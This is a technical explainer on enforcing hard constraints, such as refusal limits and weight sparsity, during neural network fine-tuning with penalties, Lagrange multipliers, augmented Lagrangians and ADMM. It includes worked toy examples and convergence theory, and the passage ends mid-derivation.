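# Enforcing hard safety constraints in neural network fine-tuning with ADMM

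## Safety limits in fine-tuning: penalties, multipliers and hard constraints

Fine-tuning takes a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data and trains it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples from one task. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general language model on its own letters. Most such models have also been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can undo some of that safety training. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an optimisation algorithm from the 1970s, might help a developer prevent this. It trains one copy of the network's weights on the task, keeps a second copy inside a permitted set, and pulls the two together. How much this can guarantee depends on the kind of limit the developer wants and on what "guarantee" means, and ADMM also has to be compared with simpler methods.

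Let θ be the model's weights and f(θ) the task loss, which training minimizes. For a language model, f is usually the average of −log π_θ(y | x) over the fine-tuning examples, where π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the desired answer y given the prompt x. Each training step changes θ slightly in a direction that lowers f. Unless the examples include refusals, f does not measure them, so nothing in the loss prevents a step from weakening them.

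*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) warned that even harmless, commonly used data sets can do this damage, though to a lesser extent than malicious ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same for two models with seven billion weights, Llama 2 and Mistral, after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment labels and code. Mixing harmful examples into the data made the damage worse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. The rate started near 0% and rose to as much as 85.7% after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so a developer who watched the task score alone would have noticed little. A few safety examples restored the refusals, which suggests that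 weights that let a model do the new task and still refuse harmful prompts may lie fairly close to the ones that ordinary fine-tuning finds.

### Writing down a limit

A developer who wants to protect the refusals can state the problem as

minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ c,

where g measures something the developer wants to keep low and c is the highest acceptable level. A θ that meets the limit is feasible. This is a hard constraint if the final model must meet it, as opposed to a preference that training may trade against the loss.

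The measure g can depend on the weights alone. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of allowing at most 50% of a network's weights to be active. One can check this limit by counting the active weights, without running the network.

The constraint can also apply to the model's outputs on listed prompts. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) require the probability of a refusal to stay above one threshold for each unsafe prompt and below another for each safe prompt. The second threshold keeps the model from refusing everything. Each prompt adds one inequality, so g has as many components as there are prompts.

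g can also be an average. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) describe the standard version, which measures how much −log π_θ of the safe answer has risen since before fine-tuning for each prompt in a safety data set, and keeps the mean rise below a set level. Safe RLHF, which trains language models using separate models of helpfulness and harm, also limits an average, the expected harm (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026).

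A limit on the average rise in loss can still allow large rises on a few prompts. If the mean loss on safe answers may rise by 0.1, the loss can stay the same on 95% of prompts and rise by 2 on the other 5%, making the safe answer about seven times less likely on each of those. Entesari and Fazlyab prove the general form of this result and limit the fraction of badly affected prompts instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps an average limit, on the ground that with a limit on every response, the worst violation dominates training and makes it brittle.

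### Fixed penalties

The common way to handle a limit is to add the measure to the loss:

minimise f(θ) + λ g(θ),

where the penalty weight λ is a fixed number that the developer picks before training. This needs no new machinery. But the level c has vanished from the formula, and λ only sets a rate of exchange between g and f. Ramirez and colleagues show what that costs in practice with a small classifier of handwritten digits and the 50% limit on active weights. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the weights active and a penalty weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then needed five more full training runs to find 0.221, which gave 50.5%, close enough for their tolerance of one percentage point.

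Tuning is laborious, but it worked in that case. In other problems it cannot work, as in the following example, a simplified variant of one that Ramirez and colleagues analyse with sines and cosines.

Let the "network" have a single weight x between 0 and 1. The loss is 1 − x², the measure is x itself, and the limit is x ≤ 0.5. The loss falls as x grows, so the best permitted choice is x = 0.5, where the loss is 0.75. The penalised objective is

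1 − x² + λx.

Its second derivative is −2 for every λ, so the curve bends downwards everywhere and its minimum on the interval is at one of the ends. The value is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = 1. The minimiser is therefore x = 1 when λ is below 1, which breaks the limit by as much as possible, and x = 0 when λ is above 1, which meets the limit but gains nothing on the task. When λ = 1, both ends have the value 1, and the point we want, x = 0.5, has the highest value on the interval, 1.25.

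If the loss is instead (1 − x)², which also falls from 1 to 0 but bends upwards, the penalised minimiser becomes 1 − λ/2. Setting λ = 1 then gives exactly 0.5, and varying λ between 0 and 2 reaches every point between 0 and 1. *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) explains the contrast by plotting the best achievable pairs of loss and measure as a curve and treating the weighted sum as a tilted plane with a pebble rolling down it. Changing λ changes only the tilt. The pebble can come to rest anywhere along a convex curve, but on a concave one it always rolls to an end. Nobody can draw this curve for a real network, and Degrave and Korshunova expect it to mix both shapes. The example therefore proves that fixed penalties can fail outright, but not how often they do so in fine-tuning.

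A fixed penalty can also work if it applies only to the excess over the limit, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods of this kind from their criticism. In the example, this means adding w · max(0, x − 0.5) to the loss. Below 0.5 the added term is zero and the loss pushes x upwards. Above 0.5 the objective again bends downwards, so its minimum over that range is at one of the endpoints. The objective is 0.75 at x = 0.5 and w/2 at x = 1, so any w above 1.5 gives the right answer. This works because the penalty includes the level c. The drawbacks are that the objective has a kink at the point where training should settle, and that the developer does not know the threshold for w in advance.

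### Multipliers that training adjusts

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on the violation that training itself adjusts. The Lagrangian is

f(θ) + λ (g(θ) − c), with λ ≥ 0.

Training lowers it in θ, and after each step it updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η (g(θ) − c)),

where η is a step size. While the model breaks the limit, λ rises and the limit counts for more. When there is room to spare, λ falls, down to zero if need be. This is multiplier ascent, and with η = 0 it reduces to the fixed penalty.

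Ramirez and colleagues compared the two on a simple classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers as penalty weights and as values of η. None of the penalty weights landed on 70%; the nearest gave 75%, with 74% accuracy. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes did land on it, with 84% accuracy. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two neighbouring penalty weights on the grid, 1 and 2.15, and they concede that a finer grid might well have found a penalty weight that works. What the experiment supports is that η is much easier to choose than λ. (For language models the comparison is more contested, and a later section takes it up.)

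However, multiplier ascent does not solve the example with 1 − x². Suppose that training finds the exact minimiser in x each time, and take η = 0.3. At λ = 0 the minimiser is x = 1, which violates the constraint by 0.5, so λ rises by 0.15. After seven such updates λ is 1.05 and x jumps to 0. The constraint now has slack of 0.5, so λ drops to 0.90 and x returns to 1. The last two steps then repeat forever. The average of x over time is 0.5, but x itself is always 0 or 1.

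Taking small gradient steps in x changes how the method fails but does not fix it. With equal step sizes for x and λ, and a start at x = 0.5 and λ = 0, x rises to 1 and stays there until λ passes 2. Then x falls to 0, λ decreases to 0, and x stays at 0 because the slope of the loss there is also zero. If λ moves much faster than x, the two circle the solution instead. Ramirez and colleagues observed both kinds of failure in their own version, depending on the level of the limit.

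### The augmented Lagrangian

The trouble is curvature. At λ = 1 the Lagrangian of the example is flat at x = 0.5, as it should be at a solution, but that flat point is the top of a hill. A quadratic term can turn the hill into a valley. The augmented Lagrangian is the loss plus a multiplier term plus a quadratic penalty on the violation. For an equality g(θ) = c it is

f(θ) + λ (g(θ) − c) + (ρ/2)(g(θ) − c)²,

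and for the inequality g(θ) ≤ c, where being well inside the limit should cost nothing, it becomes

f(θ) + (1/2ρ) [ max(0, λ + ρ(g(θ) − c))² − λ² ].

The two forms agree as long as λ + ρ(g(θ) − c) is not negative. When it is negative, which happens deep inside the permitted region, the second form adds nothing to the gradient. Here ρ is the strength of the quadratic term. In ADMM, the same symbol is the strength of the term that pulls the two copies of the weights together.

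Put λ = 1 into the example. Near the limit the objective is 1 − x² + (x − 0.5) + (ρ/2)(x − 0.5)², and expanding the squares leaves

0.75 + (ρ/2 − 1)(x − 0.5)².

If ρ is below 2, the objective still peaks at x = 0.5 and its minimisers are the two ends of the interval. At ρ = 2, the objective equals 0.75 everywhere. Above 2, x = 0.5 is a strict minimum. The one-sided form then applies for x below 0.5 − 1/ρ, where the objective is 1 − x² − 1/(2ρ). This stays above 0.75, so x = 0.5 is the minimum over the whole interval.

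This used the correct multiplier, which a developer would not know. The standard procedure finds it by minimising over θ and then setting λ to max(0, λ + ρ(g(θ) − c)), over and over. In the example the distance between λ and 1 shrinks by a factor of 2/(ρ − 2) in each round and changes sign, so the procedure needs ρ above 4 if it starts from a wrong multiplier. With ρ = 10 and a start at λ = 0 it goes quickly:

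| Round | λ before | x | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 0.469 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.508 | 1.016 |
| 4 | 1.016 | 0.498 | 0.996 |

Without a multiplier, the quadratic term leaves x over the limit. The first round stops at 0.625, and raising ρ to 100 would still leave x at about 0.51. In *Constrained Differential Optimization*, the 1987 paper that brought these methods to neural networks, Platt and Barr compare such penalties to rubber bands, because a machine made of them never holds together perfectly. They added multipliers, saw the same oscillation in a decoding problem, and damped it with a quadratic term. Any strength from 0.02 to 2.0 worked for that problem.

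In more than one dimension, the classical convergence result is local. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) restate it in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. Under regularity conditions, every strict local solution of the constrained problem has a threshold for ρ above which the augmented Lagrangian is strictly convex at that solution. Simple descent in θ and ascent in λ then converge to the solution if they start close enough to it. The threshold is unknown for a real network, and a very large ρ slows training by making the objective badly conditioned.

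### Three meanings of "hard"

Writers on constrained training call a limit hard in three different senses, and a method can deliver one of them without the others.

The weakest requirement is that the model meets the limit at the end of training. Multipliers and augmented Lagrangians are meant to achieve this. In the table above, x exceeds the limit in rounds 1 and 3, which does no harm if only the final model is used. Training stops after finitely many steps, so developers usually tolerate a small violation. They can check the final model by counting its active weights or running the listed prompts, and discard it if it fails.

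In a stricter sense, enforcing a limit means that the model meets it at every training step. This matters if training can stop at any moment, or if the model acts on the world while it learns. Ramirez and colleagues list methods that achieve this when the permitted set has a simple structure, such as projection, which replaces a point with the nearest permitted one. Entesari and Fazlyab attempt it for language models, where the permitted set lacks such structure. They take the ordinary fine-tuning direction and, whenever it would raise g too fast given how close g is to its limit, subtract just enough of the gradient of g to correct this. At the limit, no permitted direction raises g. Their guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient, but training estimates both from small random batches, so violations can still occur. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a safety margin to make these rarer.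 ADMM falls between the two senses because it keeps two copies of the weights. The second copy meets the limit after every projection, but the copy that learns from the data may violate it until the two agree.

In the strictest sense, a hard safety constraint means that the model meets the limit on every future input. This is probably what people imagine when they hear the term, but neither penalties nor multipliers guarantee it. Hounie and colleagues state their limit for practically every prompt that the distribution can produce, but they train on a finite sample, with one multiplier for each prompt in it. Prompts outside the sample have no multiplier, so a model could refuse every harmful request in the sample and still comply with a rewording of one of them.

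A limit on the weights, such as requiring half of them to be zero, holds for every prompt. But we can draw conclusions about safety from it only if someone has also proved that every network within the limit behaves acceptably on all the inputs in question.

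## How ADMM separates the training loss from the constraint

ADMM came out of French work on solving partial differential equations numerically. Stanford University's reference page, *ADMM*, lists the early papers by Glowinski and Marrocco (1975) and by Gabay and Mercier (1976). Eckstein (2022) recounts in slides on the method's history that its inventors saw it work before anyone had analysed it mathematically, and that more than 20 years then passed before it became popular. The standard reference is now *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* by Boyd, Parikh and colleagues, including Eckstein (2011). It presents ADMM mainly as a way to spread a large statistical problem over many computers. In constrained fine-tuning, ADMM is instead used to put the training loss in one subproblem and the constraint in the other.

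### Deriving the three updates

Let C be the set of permitted weights. The developer wants to minimise f(θ) with θ in C. One can write this without a separate constraint by using the indicator function I_C, which is 0 inside C and infinite outside:

minimise f(θ) + I_C(θ).

Gradient descent cannot do anything with this formula, because the indicator is flat inside C and infinite outside it. So ADMM gives each term its own variables and requires the two to agree:

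minimise f(θ) + I_C(z) subject to θ = z.

The solutions are the same as before. But the only constraint that now links the two terms is an equality, and the augmented Lagrangian can handle equalities. It needs one multiplier for each weight. If y is the vector of these multipliers, the augmented Lagrangian is

f(θ) + I_C(z) + yᵀ(θ − z) + (ρ/2)‖θ − z‖².

Setting u = y/ρ and completing the square gives the form that most papers use:

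f(θ) + I_C(z) + (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖² − (ρ/2)‖u‖².

ADMM minimises this over θ with z and u held still, then over z with θ and u held still, and then updates the multiplier:

θ ← the minimiser of f(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖²

z ← Π_C(θ + u)

u ← u + θ − z

Here Π_C is projection onto C. The θ-update is ordinary training with one extra loss term, whose gradient is ρ(θ − z + u). This term acts like weight decay, except that it pulls the weights towards z − u instead of zero. Minimising the loss of a large network exactly is infeasible, so in practice this update is a series of gradient steps.

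The z-update is a projection because only two terms contain z. The indicator restricts z to C, and the quadratic term is then minimized at the point of C nearest to θ + u. This step does not use the loss or the training data, and its result does not depend on the value of ρ.

The last update adds the current difference between the copies to u, so u is the running sum of those differences if it starts at zero. The new u is also the part that the latest projection removed from the sum of θ and the old u.

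In each round, ADMM minimises over θ and z separately, once each, so the constraint never appears in the step that trains the network. Minimising over both together would give the augmented Lagrangian method of the previous section. For a fixed θ, the best z is the projection of θ + u, and substituting it turns the quadratic term into the one-sided penalty given there, at least for a simple upper limit on a weight.

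### A convex example

For example, the loss ½(θ − 3)² is smallest at θ = 3, but the constraint θ ≤ 1 moves the best value to θ = 1. With ρ = 1, the θ-update is θ = (3 + z − u)/2, and the projection sets z = min(θ + u, 1). Both z and u start at 0.

| Round | θ | z | u | Gap θ − z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.375 | 1 | 1.625 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1.1875 | 1 | 1.8125 | 0.1875 |
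| 5 | 1.0938 | 1 | 1.9063 | 0.0938 |

The trained copy moves away from the limit in round 2 because its target z − u has risen from 0 to 0.5. After that, its distance from the limit halves every round. The feasible copy stays at 1 from the first projection onwards, and ρu tends to 2. This is the force needed to hold x at the limit, because the loss has slope −2 at x = 1 and so pushes x upwards with strength 2.

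A quadratic penalty alone leaves x over the limit, because its push is proportional to the violation and falls to zero at the limit. If we add (w/2)(x − 1)² for x above 1, the minimiser is (3 + w)/(1 + w), which is 2 for w = 1, the value of ρ above, and 1.2 for w = 9. In ADMM the push is ρ(θ − z + u), which can stay at 2 when θ and z are equal because u has accumulated their earlier differences.

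### What the multiplier and ρ still do

ADMM still needs a multiplier, and you still have to choose a coupling strength. In the example, ρu follows the same rule that the previous section gave for λ. With the nonconvex loss 1 − x² and the limit x ≤ 0.5, if ADMM starts at z = 0.5 and u = 0 with ρ = 10, the trained copy also passes through the same values as x in the augmented Lagrangian table.

In the penalty and multiplier methods, λ penalizes violations of g(θ) ≤ c, and training needs the gradient of g to respond to that penalty. In ADMM, ρ and u penalize disagreement between the two copies of the weights, regardless of the limit, and projection enforces the limit. A developer can therefore impose limits for which g has no useful gradient, such as a maximum number of nonzero weights. The drawback is that the multiplier u has as many components as the network has weights, whereas λ is a single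 number when there is only one limit.

The choice of ρ also affects how long training takes. With ρ = 0.1 in the convex example, the gap shrinks by only about 9% a round, and the trained copy is still at 1.30 after 20 rounds. With ρ = 9, the early rounds are slow because the strong coupling keeps θ close to the old z. Both copies move together through 0.3, 0.57 and 0.81 and reach the limit in round 4. The trained copy overshoots to 1.17 in round 5, and from then on the gap shrinks tenfold every round.

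In the first three of those rounds, the gap is exactly zero although neither copy is at the solution, so a developer who stopped training as soon as the copies agreed would stop too early. Boyd and colleagues therefore track a second quantity, ρ times the distance that z moved in the last round, and stop when both it and the gap are small. They also describe a simple rule for setting ρ, which they say often works well. It doubles ρ when the gap is more than ten times the second quantity and halves ρ when the second quantity is more than ten times the gap. The scaled multiplier u must then be adjusted to keep the unscaled multiplier ρu the same, so halving ρ means doubling u.

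When the constraint set is nonconvex, a poor choice of ρ can slow ADMM down or make it cycle without converging. *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* (Boža, 2024) reports preliminary experiments that capped the number of nonzero weights, where ADMM cycled for some values of ρ.

Using ADMM does not by itself make a limit hard. *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks* (Lavado, Soares and Micheletti, 2023) uses the same copy of the weights but replaces the indicator with a general constraint term C(z). If C(z) is finite, the z-update balances the violation against the distance from θ + u and may leave z outside the permitted set. If we replace the indicator in the convex example with 0.2 · max(0, z − 1), the first z-update gives 1.3 instead of 1, and ADMM converges to 2.8, the same result as adding this fixed penalty to the training loss without splitting the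 variables.

Lavado and colleagues also compared the methods on images of handwritten digits, with constraints such as non-negative weights. ADMM and the unsplit augmented Lagrangian both did better than fixed penalties, but the unsplit method best balanced accuracy with meeting the constraints. The networks had only about 100,000 weights, but the result suggests that the split needs some further justification when the constraint has a usable gradient.

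### Which copy to keep

Training usually stops before θ and z fully agree, which leaves the developer with two models. In round 4 of the table, θ = 1.1875 has the lower loss but breaks the limit, while z = 1 meets it. In this example, z is optimal from round 1 because the projection can only return one point. In general, z meets the constraint from the start but performs poorly at first.

A network with two weights illustrates how ADMM improves its solution. The network's output is θ₁ + θ₂, the loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)², and the constraint θ₂ = 0 prunes the second weight. Training before the constraint was imposed reached (2, 2), where the loss is zero. We start both copies of the weights there, with u = 0 and ρ = 1.

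| Round | θ | z | Loss at z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (3.33, −0.67) | (3.33, 0) | 0.22 |
| 3 | (4, −0.67) | (4, 0) | 0 |

The first projection sets θ₂ to zero, which ruins the output. The multiplier for that weight then becomes 2, which moves its target to −2, and the next θ-update has to compensate by changing θ₁. After round 3, θ₁ overshoots slightly to 4.22 before settling back at 4, and the loss at z stays below 0.03 throughout. Boža describes the same effect when pruning the layers of a language model. For a weight that the projection sets to zero, z − u has the opposite sign to the weight, so the pull towards zero is strong. Boža's procedure returns the projected weights at the end.

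How much loss the developer gives up by keeping z depends on the gap. Let L be the smoothness constant of the loss, a bound on how fast its gradient can change as the weights move. Then f(z) is higher than f(θ) by at most

‖∇f(θ)‖ · ‖θ − z‖ + (L/2)‖θ − z‖².

In round 4 of the convex example this comes to 0.36. According to Boyd and colleagues, ADMM typically reaches modest accuracy within a few tens of rounds on convex problems but can be very slow to reach high accuracy. A developer should therefore expect to stop with a gap, which is a reason to keep z if the final model must meet the limit.

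### Limits one can project onto

All this assumes that someone can compute the projection. For several limits on the weights it is easy:

| Limit on the weights | Nearest permitted point |
|---|---|
| At most k nonzero weights | Keep the k largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero |
| A weight matrix of rank at most r | Keep the r largest singular values |
| Only certain values allowed | Round each weight to the nearest allowed value |
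| Total change from the original weights at most r | If the change is longer than r, shrink it to length r |

Only the last of these sets is convex, but the projection onto each is exact. *The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) applies the three updates to language models with the limit in the top row. The coupling θ = z is linear, which most of the convergence theorems in the next section require. The variable z is a complete set of weights that a developer can load and run.

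None of these limits mentions refusals, though. A developer who cares about behaviour would like C to be the set of all weights for which the model refuses each of a list of harmful prompts with probability at least 0.9. To project a point v onto this set, one has to solve

minimise ½‖z − v‖² subject to π_z(refusal | xᵢ) ≥ 0.9 for every listed prompt xᵢ.

This problem has the same form as the original one. The loss is now a simple squared distance, but the difficult part remains, which is a set of conditions on the outputs of a large network. Solving it would require a penalty, a multiplier or an augmented Lagrangian in every round of ADMM.

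Projecting onto the permitted set can be difficult even for a tiny network. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its output for the input 1 must be at least 1. The permitted set is ab ≥ 1, which has two separate pieces, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The point (0, 0) has two nearest permitted points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Projecting (2, 0) requires solving the fourth-degree equation a⁴ − 2a³ = 1, and the nearest permitted point is about (2.11, 0.47).

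Researchers on neural network repair have studied essentially this projection. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines the task as finding the smallest change to the weights that corrects the network's answers on a finite list of inputs. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) describes retraining or fine-tuning the network on the faulty inputs with corrected outputs as one of the standard approaches. With this approach, the projection is itself a fine-tuning run.

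Exact methods exist for restricted cases. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reduces the task to a linear programme, a type of problem that standard solvers handle well. The algorithm either returns the smallest repair to a chosen layer or proves that no repair to that layer exists. It "decouples" the network, so that one set of weights determines how each nonlinear unit behaves and another computes the values. Because only one layer changes, the output is then linear in the weights being repaired. But the result is no longer an ordinary network, and every weight in the chosen layer is an unknown in the linear programme. In a seven-billion-weight language model, a single weight matrix can hold tens of millions of them.

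Nearness in weights is also an imperfect goal. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives an example in which changing one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects the faulty input but considerably alters the network's behaviour elsewhere. It therefore proposes minimising the original loss, rather than the size of the change, subject to the repair. ADMM would partly make up for a projection that harms behaviour elsewhere, since the next θ-update includes the task loss. But if the solver only roughly satisfies the refusal conditions, z is no longer feasible, which ADMM cannot correct, and the developer loses the main reason for keeping a second copy of the weights.

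### Certificates as the second group of variables

A different way to split is to leave the weights in one piece and let the second group of variables be a certificate, a set of auxiliary numbers whose existence proves that the network has a property for all inputs in a stated range. Take a network with output wx, where x lies between −1 and 1, and require that the output never exceed 1. Two non-negative numbers p and q prove this if

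p − q = w and p + q ≤ 1,

because wx = px − qx, which is at most p + q. For w = 0.8 the pair (0.8, 0) works. For w = 1.2 no pair exists, and indeed the output reaches 1.2 at x = 1.

*Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* (Soletskyi and Dalrymple, 2024) uses this kind of split to train small classifiers whose output must not exceed zero anywhere in a ball of inputs. The certificate consists of a vector and a positive semidefinite matrix (one with no negative eigenvalues), which together must satisfy an equation involving the network's weights. Any such pair gives a valid upper bound on the output, so training only has to find a pair whose bound is at most zero, even if another pair would give a tighter bound.

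The second subproblem has explicit solutions for both the vector and the matrix. The algorithm finds the vector by solving a linear system. It finds the matrix by projecting onto the positive semidefinite matrices, which means computing the eigenvalues and replacing the negative ones with zero. It repeats these steps with multiplier updates until the equation nearly holds, then takes one gradient step on the weights and recomputes the matrices that depend on them.

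A drawback of this separation is that the equation linking the weights to the certificate can be nonlinear. It is linear in the toy example, where p − q = w, but with more layers the weights multiply the certificate's numbers, and most convergence theorems for ADMM do not cover such products. The projection keeps the matrix positive semidefinite at all times, but the certificate applies to the current network only when the equation holds. If w has drifted to 1.02 while p = 1 and q = 0, then p and q are non-negative and their sum is within the limit, but the network exceeds the limit. Soletskyi and Dalrymple found that the bounds from their ADMM steps were usually imprecise, and they always recomputed the bound for the finished network with a separate solver.

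### Copying the outputs

One can also copy the network's outputs on chosen inputs. Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, do this for neural networks that control physical systems. They simulate the system under sampled disturbances, record its states and the controller's commands at each time step, and keep a second copy of these trajectories within the permitted ranges. The projection then moves each recorded value to the nearest permitted one. They considered copying the network's weights instead, which would have made the coupling linear, but rejected this because it would have required projecting onto a generally nonconvex set defined by the whole simulation.

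In principle, the same idea applies to a language model. Let Fᵢ(θ) be the log-probability of a refusal on harmful prompt i, and require it to be at least log 0.9, about −0.105. The constraint z = F(θ) links the two groups of variables. The projection raises any entry of F(θ) + u below −0.105 to that value, which a laptop could do for millions of prompts. If the model refuses a prompt with probability 0.5, its entry in F(θ) is −0.693. With u starting at zero, the first projection sets the prompt's entry in z to −0.105, and its entry in u becomes −0.588.

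The work has moved into the θ-update, which now minimises

f(θ) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ (Fᵢ(θ) − zᵢ + uᵢ)².

Computing the gradient of the second term requires backpropagating through the whole network for each harmful prompt in the batch. The feasible copy is a table of the log-probabilities a safe model would assign on those prompts, but there may be no weights that produce the table and also do well on the task. If training stops early, the developer has only θ, which may break the limit. The same problem arises in the controllers of Giacomelli and colleagues. The projected trajectories are always permitted, but the real ones are permitted only once the difference between them vanishes, and Giacomelli and colleagues say they do not prove that it will.

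This version also has no clear advantage over a plain augmented Lagrangian. If we choose the best zᵢ for each θ instead of holding it fixed, the sum becomes the one-sided quadratic penalty from the previous section, with one multiplier per prompt. Hounie and colleagues already use one multiplier per prompt without copies. Holding z fixed can even do harm. Suppose a prompt already meets the limit, with a refusal probability of 0.95 and u = 0. Until the next projection, the quadratic term penalizes any change from 0.95, including a rise to 0.99.

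Earlier work also used ADMM to split up the network itself. *Training Neural Networks Without Gradients* (Taylor, Burmeister et al., 2016) gave every layer its own variables for its inputs and outputs, so that the layers could be trained by solving small problems in closed form on thousands of processors. The constraints in that method only make the layers fit together into one network and don't limit what the trained network may do.

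### Memory

ADMM has to store z and u in addition to θ, and each is as large as a full copy of the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights at 4 bytes each, z and u together take 56 GB. Training with Adam, a common optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, already takes about 112 GB at this precision for the weights, gradients and averages, so ADMM increases memory use by half.

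Lee and colleagues reduce the extra memory from 56 GB to 14 GB by storing z and u in 8 bits and converting them back to full precision for each update. The rounding is harmless for their own constraint, because a weight that is exactly zero stays zero, but it can violate other constraints. If z lies on the edge of a ball around the original weights, rounding can push it slightly outside, and the developer would have to use a smaller ball or project again at full precision before releasing the model.

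A developer can save far more memory with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. With 40 million trainable weights, z and u take only 0.32 GB. But the developer must then be able to impose the limit through the added matrices. LoRA changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are the trained matrices. Even if B and A are sparse, W + BA need not be, and Boža rules out LoRA for pruning because one cannot easily merge the low-rank change into a sparse matrix. A limit on the size of the change is easier to impose. The set of pairs with ‖BA‖ ≤ r has no simple projection, but if B and A each have norm at most √r, their product has norm at most r. Projecting each matrix onto a ball of radius √r is easy, though it excludes some permitted changes, such as those in which B is large and A is small.

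## Convergence theorems for nonconvex losses with exact updates

When the loss and the permitted set are both convex, ADMM converges for every positive ρ. In the earlier example with the limit θ ≤ 1, ρ affected only the speed of convergence. But network losses are not convex, and neither are many useful permitted sets, such as the weight vectors with at most k nonzero entries. For these problems, convergence depends on the size of ρ and the order of the updates. *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (Wang, Yin and Zeng, 2018) proves convergence for a wide class of them, provided that each update finds an exact minimiser.

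### The theorem

The theorem allows any number of groups of variables joined by a linear equation. The last group is special, because its objective must be smooth. Constrained training has only two groups. The feasible copy z comes first, with the indicator of the permitted set C as its objective, and the trained copy θ comes last, with the loss. There are five assumptions:

| Assumption | In constrained training, with θ = z |
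|---|---|
| A1: where the coupling holds, the objective grows without bound as the variables do | True if C is bounded; otherwise the loss must grow as the permitted weights do |
| A2: whatever the other groups are, some value of the last group satisfies the coupling | True: set θ equal to z |
| A3: once the coupling terms are fixed, each group has a single best value, which changes at a bounded rate | True: fixing the coupling term fixes the weights |
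| A4: the objectives of the other groups belong to certain broad classes; the first only has to be lower semicontinuous | True if C includes its own boundary |
| A5: the gradient of the last group's objective changes at a bounded rate | The loss must have a finite smoothness constant L |

Only A1 and A5 can fail. The usual loss for language models can keep falling towards zero as the weights grow, so A1 may fail when C is unbounded, as it is when the constraint caps the number of nonzero weights. Weight decay or an additional bound on the weights fixes this.

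A5 is harder to satisfy because the weights of different layers multiply each other. For a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with loss ½(ab − 1)², the curvature in the direction of a is b², which has no upper bound. A developer would have to show separately that the trained copy stays in a bounded region. Kinks in the loss are a worse problem because they can keep ADMM from converging. Wang and colleagues give the example of minimising −|x| + |y| subject to x = y, with x between −1 and 1. However large ρ is, there is a starting point from which x jumps between −2/ρ and 2/ρ forever while y stays at 0. The next section discusses networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and so also have kinks.

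The theorem also requires the updates to run in the order z, θ, u, whereas the previous section used θ, z, u. This is a different algorithm, because u now changes right after θ instead of right after z. Lee and colleagues present their pruning method in the order θ, z, u, but the algorithm in their convergence proof updates z first. Wang and colleagues show that when minimising x(1 + y) subject to x = y, ADMM converges with either fixed order but can diverge if the order alternates during a run.

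Under these assumptions, for every sufficiently large ρ and from any starting point, θ, z and u stay bounded and have at least one limit point, meaning a point to which some subsequence of the iterates converges. Every limit point is stationary. At each one, θ = z and the force ρu cancels the gradient of the loss, so no small permitted move lowers the loss to first order. "Global" in the paper's title means that the result holds from any starting point, not that ADMM finds the best solution.

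There could still be several limit points. To show that the whole sequence converges to one, Wang and colleagues add the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which limits how flat a function F can be near a stationary point x̄. In its simplest form it requires constants c and a, with a below 1, such that near x̄

|F(x) − F(x̄)|ᵃ ≤ c ‖∇F(x)‖.

For F(x) = x² and x̄ = 0, the property holds with a = ½ and c = ½, since both sides equal |x|. The proof needs the property because the rest of the argument shows only that the squares of the step lengths have a finite sum. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet that condition, but their total length is infinite, so the weights could drift along a flat valley forever. The property makes the total length finite. It holds for functions built from polynomial equations and inequalities and for real analytic functions such as the exponential, so it is a mild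 assumption for networks without kinks.

### Why ρ must be large

The proof works because an exact θ-update ties the multiplier to the loss. At the minimiser, the gradient of the θ-objective is zero:

∇f(θ) + ρ(θ − z + u_old) = 0.

The next step sets u = u_old + θ − z, so after every round

ρu = −∇f(θ).

The multiplier therefore changes only as fast as the gradient of the loss.

Now follow the augmented Lagrangian through one round in which θ moves a distance d. The z-update cannot raise it. The θ-update minimises a function whose curvature is at least ρ − μ, which lowers the value by at least (ρ − μ)d²/2. The u-update then raises it by ρ‖θ − z‖², which is ρ times the squared change in u. Because ρu was minus the gradient before the round and is again afterwards, u changes by at most Ld/ρ, and the rise is at most L²d²/ρ. The augmented Lagrangian therefore falls over the whole round if

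L²/ρ < (ρ − μ)/2.

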